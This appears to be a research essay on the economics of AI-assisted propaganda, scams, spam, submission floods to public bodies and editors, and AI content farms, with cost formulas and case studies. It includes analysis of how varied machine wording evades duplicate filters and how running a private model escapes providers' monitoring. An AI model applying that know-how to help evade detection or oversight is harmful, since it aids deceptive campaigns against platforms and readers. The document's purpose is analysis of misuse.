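If the propagandist uses a model, a person prompts it, reads each output and either rejects it or posts it, perhaps after a light edit. The review speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can generate and check an output than write one from scratch, so the labour for one output costs w/(αL). Running the model adds an inference cost, IC. Only a share p of the outputs is usable, which means paying for 1/p outputs to get one good post:

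(w/(αL) + IC) / p

IC is usually tiny compared with wages, so the model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. If one output in four is usable, the reviewer has to work more than four times as fast as a writer.

Propagandists don't publish their payrolls, and Musser had to piece together his estimates from a few sources, most of them about Russia:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
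| Wage (w) | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour | Job adverts and press reports on Russian operations, 2014 to 2022 |
| Posts per hour (L) | 5 to 25 | Work quotas in the same reports |
| Review speed-up (α) | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI code suggestions |
| Inference cost (IC) | $0.0006 to $0.024 per output | Prices at OpenAI and Cohere, with an allowance for propagandists who run their own model |

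The top wage comes from adverts that the Internet Research Agency placed in 2014 and 2015. The bottom one comes from Cyber Front Z, a Russian propaganda outfit that offered a job to an undercover reporter from the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* in 2022. Cyber Front Z's staff had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the Agency's Twitter staff had managed five or six an hour.

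Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. A handwritten post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average. (Dividing the middle wage by the middle output gives only 36 cents, but slow writers are expensive enough to pull the average up.)

The estimate of α, which reflects how fast people can review AI output, is the shakiest, because nobody had timed propagandists doing it. Musser relied on studies of programmers, the best evidence available, even though code tolerates fewer errors than propaganda. In a Google study, programmers accepted 25% of a model's suggestions and became 6% more efficient overall, which implies an α of about 4.3. A GitHub study implies 9 to 10.5, if its programmers accepted suggestions at a similar rate.

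On average, a model became worth using once about 25% of its output was usable (95% range: 12% to 51%). Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from α. If 75% of the output were usable, the propagandist would save more than two-thirds of the cost of each post, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts (95% range: $430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser put the highest savings at about 70%.

The 25% threshold is low. In 2019, Max Weiss generated Medicaid comments with the smallest version of GPT-2 and found 48% of them usable. By that standard, models were good enough for short propaganda about three years before ChatGPT.

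The savings are less impressive by a government's standards. Musser counted the posts in Twitter's public releases of data on state-linked campaigns, which partly cover October 2018 to December 2021. Only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed ten million posts. The ten countries he listed had posted about 81 million in total, so saving 30 cents a post would come to roughly $24 million over three years. Twitter released its data irregularly, and the true volume was probably much higher. But many of the Egyptian and Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which already cost almost nothing to produce.

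China may be a bigger case, since its government fabricates 448 million comments a year by one estimate. But government employees in many different offices appear to write them, and a department saves no money if it keeps the same people on its payroll while they spend less time writing. Musser suspected that some bureaucracies would resist the technology, because a department's standing can depend on how many people it employs.

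He also considered whether companies such as OpenAI could make propaganda unprofitable by monitoring their users for it. He assumed that a propagandist who got caught would lose between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time setting up again. A 4% chance of being caught with each output would then, on average, wipe out the savings from a model whose output was usable 75% of the time. Monitoring does much less if the propagandist can download another model and run it privately. If that model was 90% as reliable as the monitored one, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

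### What error tolerance does to the cost

The cases below are illustrations, not Musser's own results. They use his average cost of 44 cents for a handwritten post and one cent for running the model.

| Case | α | p | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the post | – | – | $0.44 |
| Quick review, unreliable model | 6 | 0.25 | $0.33 |
| Quick review, reliable model | 6 | 0.9 | $0.09 |
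| No review, every output posted | – | 1 | $0.01 |
| Somebody must check the facts | 1.2 | 0.8 | $0.47 |

In the third row, for instance, the labour for one output costs $0.44 ÷ 6, or 7.3 cents. The model adds 1 cent, and dividing the 8.3-cent total by 0.9 gives 9.3 cents. The saving is 79%, higher than Musser's 70% because his averages include reviewers who are only twice as fast as writers.

The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy can change the cost only through α and p. A false post may still be usable to a propagandist, so falsehoods don't lower p, and a glance is enough to decide whether to use it, so α stays high. Somebody writing a leaflet about a medicine has to throw out or repair false outputs, which lowers p, and has to look up every claim to find them, which lowers α. The two also trade off, because a reviewer who spends longer repairing outputs will make more of them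 usable but get through fewer in an hour.

In the last row of the table, using the model loses three cents a post even though 80% of its output is usable. Breaking even would require more than about 86%. Even a perfect model would lower the cost only to 38 cents a post if the person still checked everything. For work like this, better accuracy saves money mainly when people trust the model enough to check less, or find a faster way of checking. Programmers in Musser's sources already seem to have had a faster way of checking.

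The formula also leaves out the damage from errors the reviewer misses. That omission hardly matters for most propaganda, but for careful work it makes the model look better than it is.

Posting everything without review is by far the cheapest option. If setting up the model costs $1,000, it pays for itself after about 2,300 posts. Musser thought this might be workable where the aim is to distract people and the quality of any single post is unimportant. Elsewhere, an unreviewed post could expose the whole network, which matters more to a propagandist than whether the post is true. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard message refusing a request, apparently because nobody had read the output first.

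### The objection from distribution

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model meant for researchers, and somebody leaked it about a week later. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published that March, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a wave of disinformation would follow. Slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They knew of plenty of misuse by people who wanted to save time or make money, including for students' homework and search engine spam.

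Crediting Seth Lazar with the point, they explained that the cost of producing lies had never been what limited influence operations. "Spam might be similar," they added, because the hard part for a spammer is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam. They said they could be wrong, and that evidence from the next few months should count for more than anyone's argument.

They developed the objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that June. Their main example was a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The AI-generated picture was badly made, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had Twitter's blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated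 it. An old photograph of another bombing might have worked just as well. A shorter post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, summed up their view that AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a related argument about readers in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Most people see very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users, who tend to seek it out, consume most of it. These users already have more than they can read, so most of any extra supply should go unseen. The researchers relied mainly on evidence from rich democracies and allowed that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

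Narayanan and Kapoor later checked their claim about costs against real cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found that half of the uses of AI were not deceptive. For the other 39, Reason quotes their estimate that making similar content without AI would have cost "no more than a few hundred dollars" each time. That is convincing for a single picture or video that many people watch, but less so for a fake crowd, where each member needs a separate comment. At Musser's average, paying people to write a million comments would cost $440,000.

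Musser acknowledged that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The disagreement is therefore about how much saving money on writing matters to the whole operation. If getting one post in front of real readers costs $4, cutting the cost of writing it from 44 cents to 9 cents reduces the total by only 8%.

Distribution involves two jobs, getting a post onto a platform and getting people to read it, and the first has become very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the global average price of the text-message verification that a new fake account needs at 10 cents for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One large supplier's verifications for US Facebook accounts worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90%. Testers who bought fake engagement on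 seven platforms in 2025 got more than 100,000 interactions from over 30,000 fake accounts, and Small Wars Journal reports that the platforms detected few of them.

The same Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments. At roughly five cents each, a posted comment cost about a ninth of what Musser estimated for the writing alone. Sellers presumably kept the price down by using generic or copied text. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that bulk text was already cheap, but it suggests that posting was cheap too. The attention of real people remained scarce. The same ten euros could instead buy 90,000 fake views, which raise a view count without anyone watching.

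*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that social context was a key bottleneck in getting material to reach people or resonate with them, and it disagrees with accounts that focus on quality, cost or distribution. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. An openly artificial joke still has to suit its audience, and cheap generation doesn't guarantee that.

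Lower costs can also let in people who could not have afforded a campaign before. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made this point to Ingram in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, though she did not think volume was the main worry either. The saving may be trivial for large states, but it might be decisive for a small political consultancy with no writers on staff. Musser's model leaves out such newcomers because it starts with an existing operation.

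### Do scammers want better writing?

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about spam relied on an older argument that scammers benefit from bad writing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, wrote about emails that promise a share of a fortune for help moving it abroad, and then ask for fees. The puzzle was that nearly everybody has heard of these emails, yet 51% of those collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country.

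Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence. Most people who reply will eventually realise what is going on, and the time spent on them is wasted. Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net profit from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing somebody who won't. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

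d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the profit from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure for the scam to make money. Herley guessed that the share for Nigerian scams was one in 10,000 or lower. A ridiculous letter would then be useful because it drives away sceptics before they take up the scammer's time.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose each victim pays $1,000:

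| Letter | Replies | Victims | Profit if each reply costs $20 | Profit if each reply costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | –$10,000 | $9,500 |
| Ridiculous | 100 | 8 | $6,000 | $7,950 |

At $20 a reply, a scammer who sends the plausible letter finds more victims but loses money. If scammers were really in this position, a model that wrote more convincing opening emails would leave them worse off.

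The evidence that Nigerian scammers made their stories implausible on purpose is weak. Jenna Burrell, who studied West African scammers in person, raised two objections to Herley's theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor added to their article as an update. Herley had assumed that scammers had no practical need to mention Nigeria because they could easily collect money in another country, but Burrell said that moving money from abroad was not easy for them. She also observed that their stories had become more plausible over time, while Herley's theory implies that they would become less plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a compelling reason not to rely on his account of Nigerian scams.

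Herley inferred scammers' intentions from their emails alone, whereas Burrell did fieldwork in Ghana. She and a guide spent months in internet cafes in Accra, the capital, in 2004 and 2010, according to Willamette Week's *Hotseat Jenna Burrell*. *Problematic Empowerment* (Burrell, 2008) describes scammers building dramatic stories out of Western stereotypes about African corruption and violence. Stories that look absurd to a sceptical recipient may have been attempts to tell Westerners what they already believed, though fieldwork in Ghana can't show what every Nigerian scammer intended.

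Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* offers simpler explanations than Herley's. New scammers may have copied relatives and friends who had succeeded with the same story. Some victims also travelled to check that the business was real, and it is easier to stage a meeting with a fake Nigerian minister if you live in Nigeria. Herley had no figures on which letters made money, so the common ones might have been written by unsuccessful beginners.

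These criticisms may undermine his explanation of the letters, but not his arithmetic. Handling replies takes labour, which a model could do. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that this was the real danger and that tests of opening emails missed it. Scams that build up trust before asking for money can take weeks or months of work. With a model, one person with a laptop could run hundreds of these conversations at once, in any language, and the model's tendency to confidently make things up would help it deal with awkward questions. In the table, that means moving from the $20 column to the 50-cent one, where the plausible letter earns more because the scammer no longer needs to scare off sceptics to avoid paying for wasted conversations.

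Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that the biggest threat from LLMs in both fraud and disinformation was probably personalised conversation rather than cheaper messages. But LLMs still had to compete with very cheap and often captive workers. SC World describes scams in which gangs asked for money after about 60 exchanges, people still handled most of the conversation, and the gangs apparently managed with forced labour.

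### The value of making every copy different

Fake campaigns could already save on writing by posting copies of one text, or "copypasta". Musser's 44-cent figure reflects this, since he based it on how many posts people produced in a shift, however they produced them. But copies make a campaign easier to detect. A model can write each post afresh, so Musser thought his figures captured the savings fairly well but understated the improvement in quality. His summary for a general audience, CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, adds that such posts may be harder to detect than a human campaign full of copies.

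If platforms block duplicates, cheaper writing also helps with distribution, because newly worded text is more likely to get through. This is a good reply to the objection that distribution, not writing, was the bottleneck. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reports that scammers have used LLMs to create dozens or even hundreds of fake web pages with different wording. The text was much better than older synonym-swapping tools could produce, and it was harder for filters that look for particular phrases to catch.

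How much this helps depends on what else the filter examines. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* expected the worst trouble on platforms that judge posts by their content, and less at companies such as Meta that are better at checking who is behind an account. It guessed that Gmail's spam filter was also vulnerable, because anybody can send email from anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor thought different wording would help phishing emails "only slightly (if at all)", since filters already check the sender and look for the dangerous link or attachment. The Storm botnet supports their view, since it varied every message, yet most of its reporting machines were on a public blocklist in 2008.

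Varied wording is most useful to people pretending to be a crowd. Twenty identical restaurant reviews, letters to a politician or comments to a regulator look suspicious even without detection software. These texts are also valuable enough to justify paying for original wording. The broadband industry paid about 49 cents a comment in a 2017 campaign, so another cent for each would hardly have mattered.

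A hoax like the Pentagon picture needs no variation, because it works when thousands of real people share the same thing. An openly organised petition doesn't need it either, because identical letters are normal there. The accounts that filled Twitter with verses from the Quran would get better text from a model but no real saving. A fraudster who writes to one company's accountant needs the right names and a believable request, and would gain little from a thousand other versions.

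Mass spam needs variation to get past filters but earns too little to pay for much of it. GPT-3.5, the cheaper of OpenAI's two main models in 2023, cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4 by Musser's figures. Even so, using it to write a message of 40 tokens (words or fragments of words) would have cost about ten times what Storm's average pharmacy email earned in 2008. A spammer working at that scale would have done better to have the model write a few hundred templates once, then mix them with the kind of program that Storm already used.

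## Floods of submissions to people who must read them, 2022 to 2026

Musser's formula includes only the sender's costs. People who have to deal with submissions, such as editors, moderators and complaints officers, must do the checking that the sender skipped. A model can write a submission in seconds, but checking whether it is true may take as long as before.

When a go-kart track was at risk of losing its lease because other people wanted the car park it uses, its operators appealed for help on social media. *Building the canals before the flood*, by the non-profit RadicalxChange, reports that supporters used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the council, nearly all in favour of the track. An operator gleefully pointed out that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read.

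That is about 94 words per submission, and 45 eight-hour days would allow nearly six minutes for each. Reading 94 words takes much less time than that, so the figure makes sense only if staff also have to record, summarise or answer what they read. The table also assumes that each submission took 30 seconds to generate and send, and that one in five contained a factual claim that would take half an hour to check.

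| Task | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and send (assumed) | 30 seconds | 31 hours |
| Read at 240 words a minute | 23 seconds | 24 hours |
| Process fully (the operator's figure) | 5.9 minutes | 360 hours |
| Check the facts in one in five (assumed) | 30 minutes | 368 hours |

Staff would need less time just to read the submissions than supporters spent sending them. The imbalance comes from processing and checking, which together take 728 hours, more than 23 times as long as generating the text. The supporters also share their 31 hours of work, while only a few employees handle the 728 hours.

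A recipient looking for a few good submissions must also spend time judging the bad ones. If each submission takes t hours to judge and a share q is worth having, finding a good one takes an average of t/q hours. Bad submissions lower q, and fluent ones may also raise t because the reader can no longer reject them for clumsy writing.

### Volunteers, editors and moderators

The first well-known case was the flood of ChatGPT answers that led Stack Overflow to ban them in December 2022. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators as explaining that posting these answers was "substantially harmful to the site" because too few were correct. The moderators banned correct answers too, because they wanted to avoid the work of sorting them from the incorrect ones.

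*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after the ban and found that Stack Overflow's users changed how they wrote answers. But moderators could not reliably prove that an answer came from a model. In 2023 the company told them to stop suspending people suspected of using one, because it believed they were punishing too many innocent users. Many moderators then went on strike for about two months.

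The ban became permanent. According to Techzine, a later justification was that users expect human answers, that AI can't reliably cite sources, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily get one elsewhere. Programmers did get AI answers elsewhere, and new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The number had already fallen by almost half between its peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't account for the whole decline.

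The company rejects the idea that the site is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community as saying that such predictions confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge. The ban protected volunteers from having to check generated answers, but it couldn't keep people asking questions. Many programmers would apparently rather check a chatbot's answer themselves, by running the code, than wait for a stranger to write one.

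*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, pays by the word and accepts stories from anyone. Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, caught around ten plagiarised or fake submissions in a normal month. He rejected about 100 such submissions in January 2023 and 500 in the first 20 days of February, when he also received some 700 genuine stories. He then closed submissions. Clarke said that many of the machine-written stories came from people following online advice about making quick money, and that the stories were bad and easy to recognise. Somebody still had to open each one. The magazine reopened in March with better ways of sorting its submissions.

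In September 2023 Amazon limited authors who self-publish through its Kindle service to three new titles a day, though it said it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers. It also began requiring them to tell Amazon, but not their readers, if a book contained AI-generated text. The limit still allows more than a thousand books a year, so it affects hardly anyone who writes their own books. It also does little to help readers choose among the remaining titles.

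Wikipedia's editors normally discuss for a week whether to delete an article. In August 2025 the English-language edition allowed administrators to delete one immediately if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output. The signs include sentences addressed to the person who requested the text, and references to publications that don't exist. This reduces the work of dealing with the worst articles, but editors still need to fully check a generated article that has real references and no such sentences. In March 2026 the editors banned the use of LLMs to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for copy-editing and translation.

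Researchers use the website arXiv to publish papers before formal peer review. At the end of October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Review articles survey other people's work and position papers argue for an opinion, so an author can produce either without new data or experiments. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and its moderators found that most were little more than annotated lists of references. The rule did not affect papers reporting new research. It transfers the checking to journal and conference reviewers, who are also mostly volunteers.

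### Security reports to curl

The best numbers on reviewers' time come from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying rewards to people who found security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained in January 2024 about reports in which a language model had invented a convincing flaw. By July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, or low-quality AI-generated material. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for at least half an hour, and sometimes several hours.

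More than 15% of reports described a real flaw before 2025, but fewer than 5% did that year. With three people each spending half an hour on a report, the work needed to find one real flaw rose from about 10 hours to 30. People who had merely misunderstood the code, with or without a chatbot, probably caused much of this increase, since Stenberg blamed AI for only a fifth of the reports.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Until then, sending a false report took almost no effort and offered a small chance of money, so senders had little reason to care about accuracy. Ending the rewards removed that incentive, but it also took income away from honest researchers, who had earned over $100,000 in total.

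By April, Stenberg was describing a new problem. The worthless reports had almost stopped, but the team was still overworked because it was receiving more good ones than ever, nearly all of them found with help from AI. The end of the rewards may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but it can't explain the increase in good reports, which probably came from better models.

### Courts and public services

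Many of the people who send generated text to public bodies have a genuine case. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) defined "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused rise in the number or complexity of requests that seriously strains a service. They found 84 likely instances among 2,288 services in 12 countries. The AI usually just wrote the text, and a person did everything else. Most of the people making the requests were acting in good faith, though a few had submitted fake medical certificates or organised mass filings.

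Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. Several of these courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Claimants now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, but Schmitz and his co-authors found no evidence that such challenges have become more likely to succeed.

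The 84 cases can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if an official or another reputable source had already blamed AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Officials can also recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a short form filled in by software. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum found rising numbers at Britain's main complaints services but little direct evidence that AI had contributed to the rise.

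A senior caseworker for the Labour Party said that AI had helped to create half the emails her team received, according to Kommersant's summary of a report in *The Guardian* (2026). She described these emails as a trickle in 2024 that had since become an avalanche.

Errors matter more in a lawsuit than in spam, because a judge can punish the person who makes them. They also take up the time of everyone else in the case. *When AI floods government services*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions a case in which a court and a municipality spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on sources that didn't exist. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints by people who represent themselves in American federal courts. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that software flagged as AI-written cited sources about 51% more densely than complaints from before the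 AI period. A model can write a citation in a moment, but a clerk has to look it up whether or not it is real.

### The rise in consumer complaints

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies, and passes them to the companies for a reply. In October 2026 Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributed the increase to ordinary people who finally had the tools to file, and credited this explanation to Schmitz's research. The Bureau's own totals, from CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), show a large increase but a less simple history:

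| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | – |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

The 2025 total was five times the 2022 total, if the 2022 total was about halfway between those for 2021 and 2023. But complaints also nearly tripled in the two years before 2021, without chatbots to help the public. Growth then slowed, even though ChatGPT was available throughout 2023. The doubling began only in 2024.

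*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that models had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints by 2024. Applied to all of that year's complaints, this would be about 574,000. The total rose by 1.53 million, so AI could explain little more than a third of the increase, even if none of those people would have complained without it. This ceiling is rough, because the estimate covers only complaints whose text the Bureau published, and the share may have been much higher in 2025.

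CFPB officials offer a less flattering explanation than Chen's, blaming credit repair firms that use the complaint system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and companies that dispute accurate information to raise people's credit scores. They also list AI tools as a cause. "Credit washers" try to get real debts erased from their records by disputing them. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* found heavy use of copied templates, with some postcodes in Texas, Florida and Georgia at more than ten times the average rate. Copied templates point to organised filing, but they are weak evidence of AI, because AI would have made it easy to word each complaint differently.

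American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* also describes a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025 and quotes an analyst who thought legitimate complaints and fraud were both rising.

There can also be more complaints than people complaining, because someone with an error on a credit report can complain about as many as four companies in one session. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud, and 63,000 because an unauthorised third party had sent them. Together these were 9% of the complaints the Bureau forwarded, and a single credit agency returned most of them. The companies may have missed other abuses, but they have an interest in calling complaints fraudulent.

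Companies reported fixing something, such as an entry on a credit report, in 37% of cases. That would be a very high success rate for spam, but it doesn't prove that 37% of the complaints were valid. Companies had been inconsistent about what they counted as a fix, and an agency may find it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to verify it. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which complaints written with AI were more likely to win relief. If AI caused the difference, it made the complaints more effective, and many of the people who benefit are telling the truth.

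Ordinary people with reasonable grievances probably account for a good part of the flood, but the Bureau's figures don't support Chen's claim that they explain all of it. It will now be harder to find out how much they explain. Researchers had used the text of complaints to estimate how many people were writing with AI, but in August 2026 the Bureau announced that it would stop publishing that text because it considered the information one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

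### What the remedies cost honest contributors

| Remedy | Example | Cost to honest contributors | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on generated text | Stack Overflow | False accusations, and no help with writing | Text that nobody recognises as generated |
| Limit per person | Amazon | Very little, if the limit is generous | Many people who each send one item |
| Fee | Australia, for information requests (considered) | Highest for people with little money | Anyone who expects to gain more than the fee |
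| Identity check | CFPB | Less privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents or phone | Real people sending generated text |
| End of payment | curl | Lost income for skilled contributors | People who want recognition or have other motives |
| Prior review elsewhere | arXiv | Months of delay | Bad papers that pass the review |
| Closed channel | *Clarkesworld*, for a few weeks | Everyone loses access | Nothing, while it lasts |

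Of these measures, a generous limit on the number of submissions burdens honest people least, provided that the flood comes from a few senders. If a magazine allows two stories a month, most writers will never notice, but somebody with 50 generated stories would need 25 identities to submit them all that month. A $2 fee per story works similarly, since it would cost that person $100. Neither would have helped with the go-kart track if thousands of supporters had sent one message each. To prevent a 4,000-page letter, a court would need to limit length rather than number.

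Limits work only if people can't open more accounts, which is why Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services. These systems can also fill in known details automatically, which makes applying easier for people entitled to help. Over 100 jurisdictions have such a system, though the quality varies greatly. A small magazine can't build one, and Clarke rejected commercial identity checks because they didn't cover some parts of the world, so using them would have amounted to banning writers from entire countries.

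The CFPB's changes show how quickly the burdens on people who complain can add up. Since February 2026, people have had to click through warnings that tell them to dispute an error with the credit agency before complaining to the Bureau. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, objected that people must also agree to "onerous and legally dubious" statements about their eligibility. According to NerdWallet's *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)*, complainants now need both a mobile phone number and an email address.

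A credit repair firm can learn these steps once and repeat them for every client, but someone with a single complaint has to work them out from scratch. Experts told National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that the added steps would deter legitimate complaints. In November 2026, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* reported that complaints were still rising while fewer people were getting relief. That could mean more of the complaints were bad, companies were taking them less seriously, or the Bureau had changed what counts as relief.

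Recipients can also use AI. Governments introduced it in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually for one step, such as sorting comments or spotting fake medical certificates. This puts little burden on honest contributors if a person still makes the decision, but it may not save much time. In the go-kart example, a program that summarised every submission perfectly would save the council at most 24 hours of reading and leave it with hundreds of hours of answering and checking.

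## Content farms and the machine-written share of the web, 2023 to 2026

A content farm publishes its own pages, so nobody has to accept them before they can earn money. Most of the income comes from programmatic advertising, in which software auctions the space on a page to advertisers while the page loads. The owner signs up with an advertising network such as Google's AdSense and gets a small payment when visitors see or click the adverts. If a page costs C dollars to produce, attracts V visits and earns R dollars per thousand visits, the profit is:

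V × R / 1,000 − C

The costs below are illustrations, and R is $5.

| Who writes the article | Cost | Visits needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced writer | $200 | 40,000 |
| A freelancer on a small flat fee | $15 | 3,000 |
| A model, with no review | $0.10 | 20 |

If an article needs only 20 visits to cover its cost, a site can profitably publish on subjects that only a few dozen people will ever look up. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes 18 websites whose advertising income went to a single AdSense account. Each covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. At the costs in the table, producing that many would cost $29,000 with a model and about $4.4 million with freelancers.

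Like Musser's formula, this one has no term for truth. A false statement lowers a content farm's profit only if it drives away visitors or advertisers, which is unlikely.

Sites made up mostly of machine-written text seem to depend on visitors who arrive once from a search engine, read a page and leave. He and Govindan compared about 10,000 such sites with nearly 14,000 others. Of the machine-written sites, 2.3% used newsletter services or similar tools for building an audience, compared with 7.1% of the others, and 3.1% asked for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6%.

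Advertisers often don't know where their adverts appear. In October 2025 a site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer, but Coca-Cola wasn't a Super Bowl sponsor. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the story carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. A false story can earn more than a true one if it is more surprising and attracts more clicks.

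Some farms don't need human visitors. The 32 nearly identical sites that He and Govindan found had no adverts and published general articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. They all linked to sites that pay a Russian network for links, because search engines tend to rank a page higher when more sites link to it. The articles only had to look enough like real ones for a search engine to count the links.

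### Counting AI-run news sites

In May 2023, NewsGuard published its first count, *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), which listed 49 news and information sites in seven languages that appeared to be mostly or entirely machine-written. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found the sites by searching for phrases that chatbots use when they refuse a request or reach a limit, and every site on the list had published at least one. One article announced that President Biden had died, followed by a chatbot's apology that it could not complete the prompt because fabricating such news was unethical. Another site's "About" page still had blanks for the founder's name and the date.

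Most of the 49 sites did not spread misinformation. Many summarised or rewrote other outlets' articles, and one seemed to draw mainly on CNN. Copying a true story is an easy way to fill a page, and the copy is often true too. An accurate copy of a CNN story still harms CNN, which paid for the reporting.

By March 2026 the count had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages, as Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. That is 61 times the first figure, but NewsGuard had changed its method. The earlier search for error messages could find only the most careless operators. The newer system scans sites with a classifier that estimates whether AI wrote the text, and analysts then review the results.

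NewsGuard said the number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 in a year, more than the whole list, so the pace must have picked up recently. Better detection may explain part of the faster pace. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. The list included 358 sites that belonged to a pro-Russian influence operation, whose main aim was presumably not advertising.

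NewsGuard's count is probably much too low. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's total for all languages, although the two lists may define a fake news site differently. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of them, an average of at least 25 sites each, so the number of sites is a poor guide to how many people gain from them. The sites translated or paraphrased real journalism, and many aimed to appear in Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's app.

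### Images and videos on social media

The same business exists on social media, where the platform's recommendations bring in the visitors. In 2024 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein published a study of 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images drew hundreds of millions of engagements and views. One was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Facebook showed the images to many people who didn't follow the pages, and some commenters appeared not to realise the images were AI-generated.

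Some of the pages sent people to content farms outside Facebook. Others tried to sell products that didn't exist or to collect personal details, and many had no obvious purpose beyond gaining followers. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that were already posting AI images, so their study shows how far such images can spread but not what share of Facebook they make up.

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video. On Instagram, only 13 posts did.

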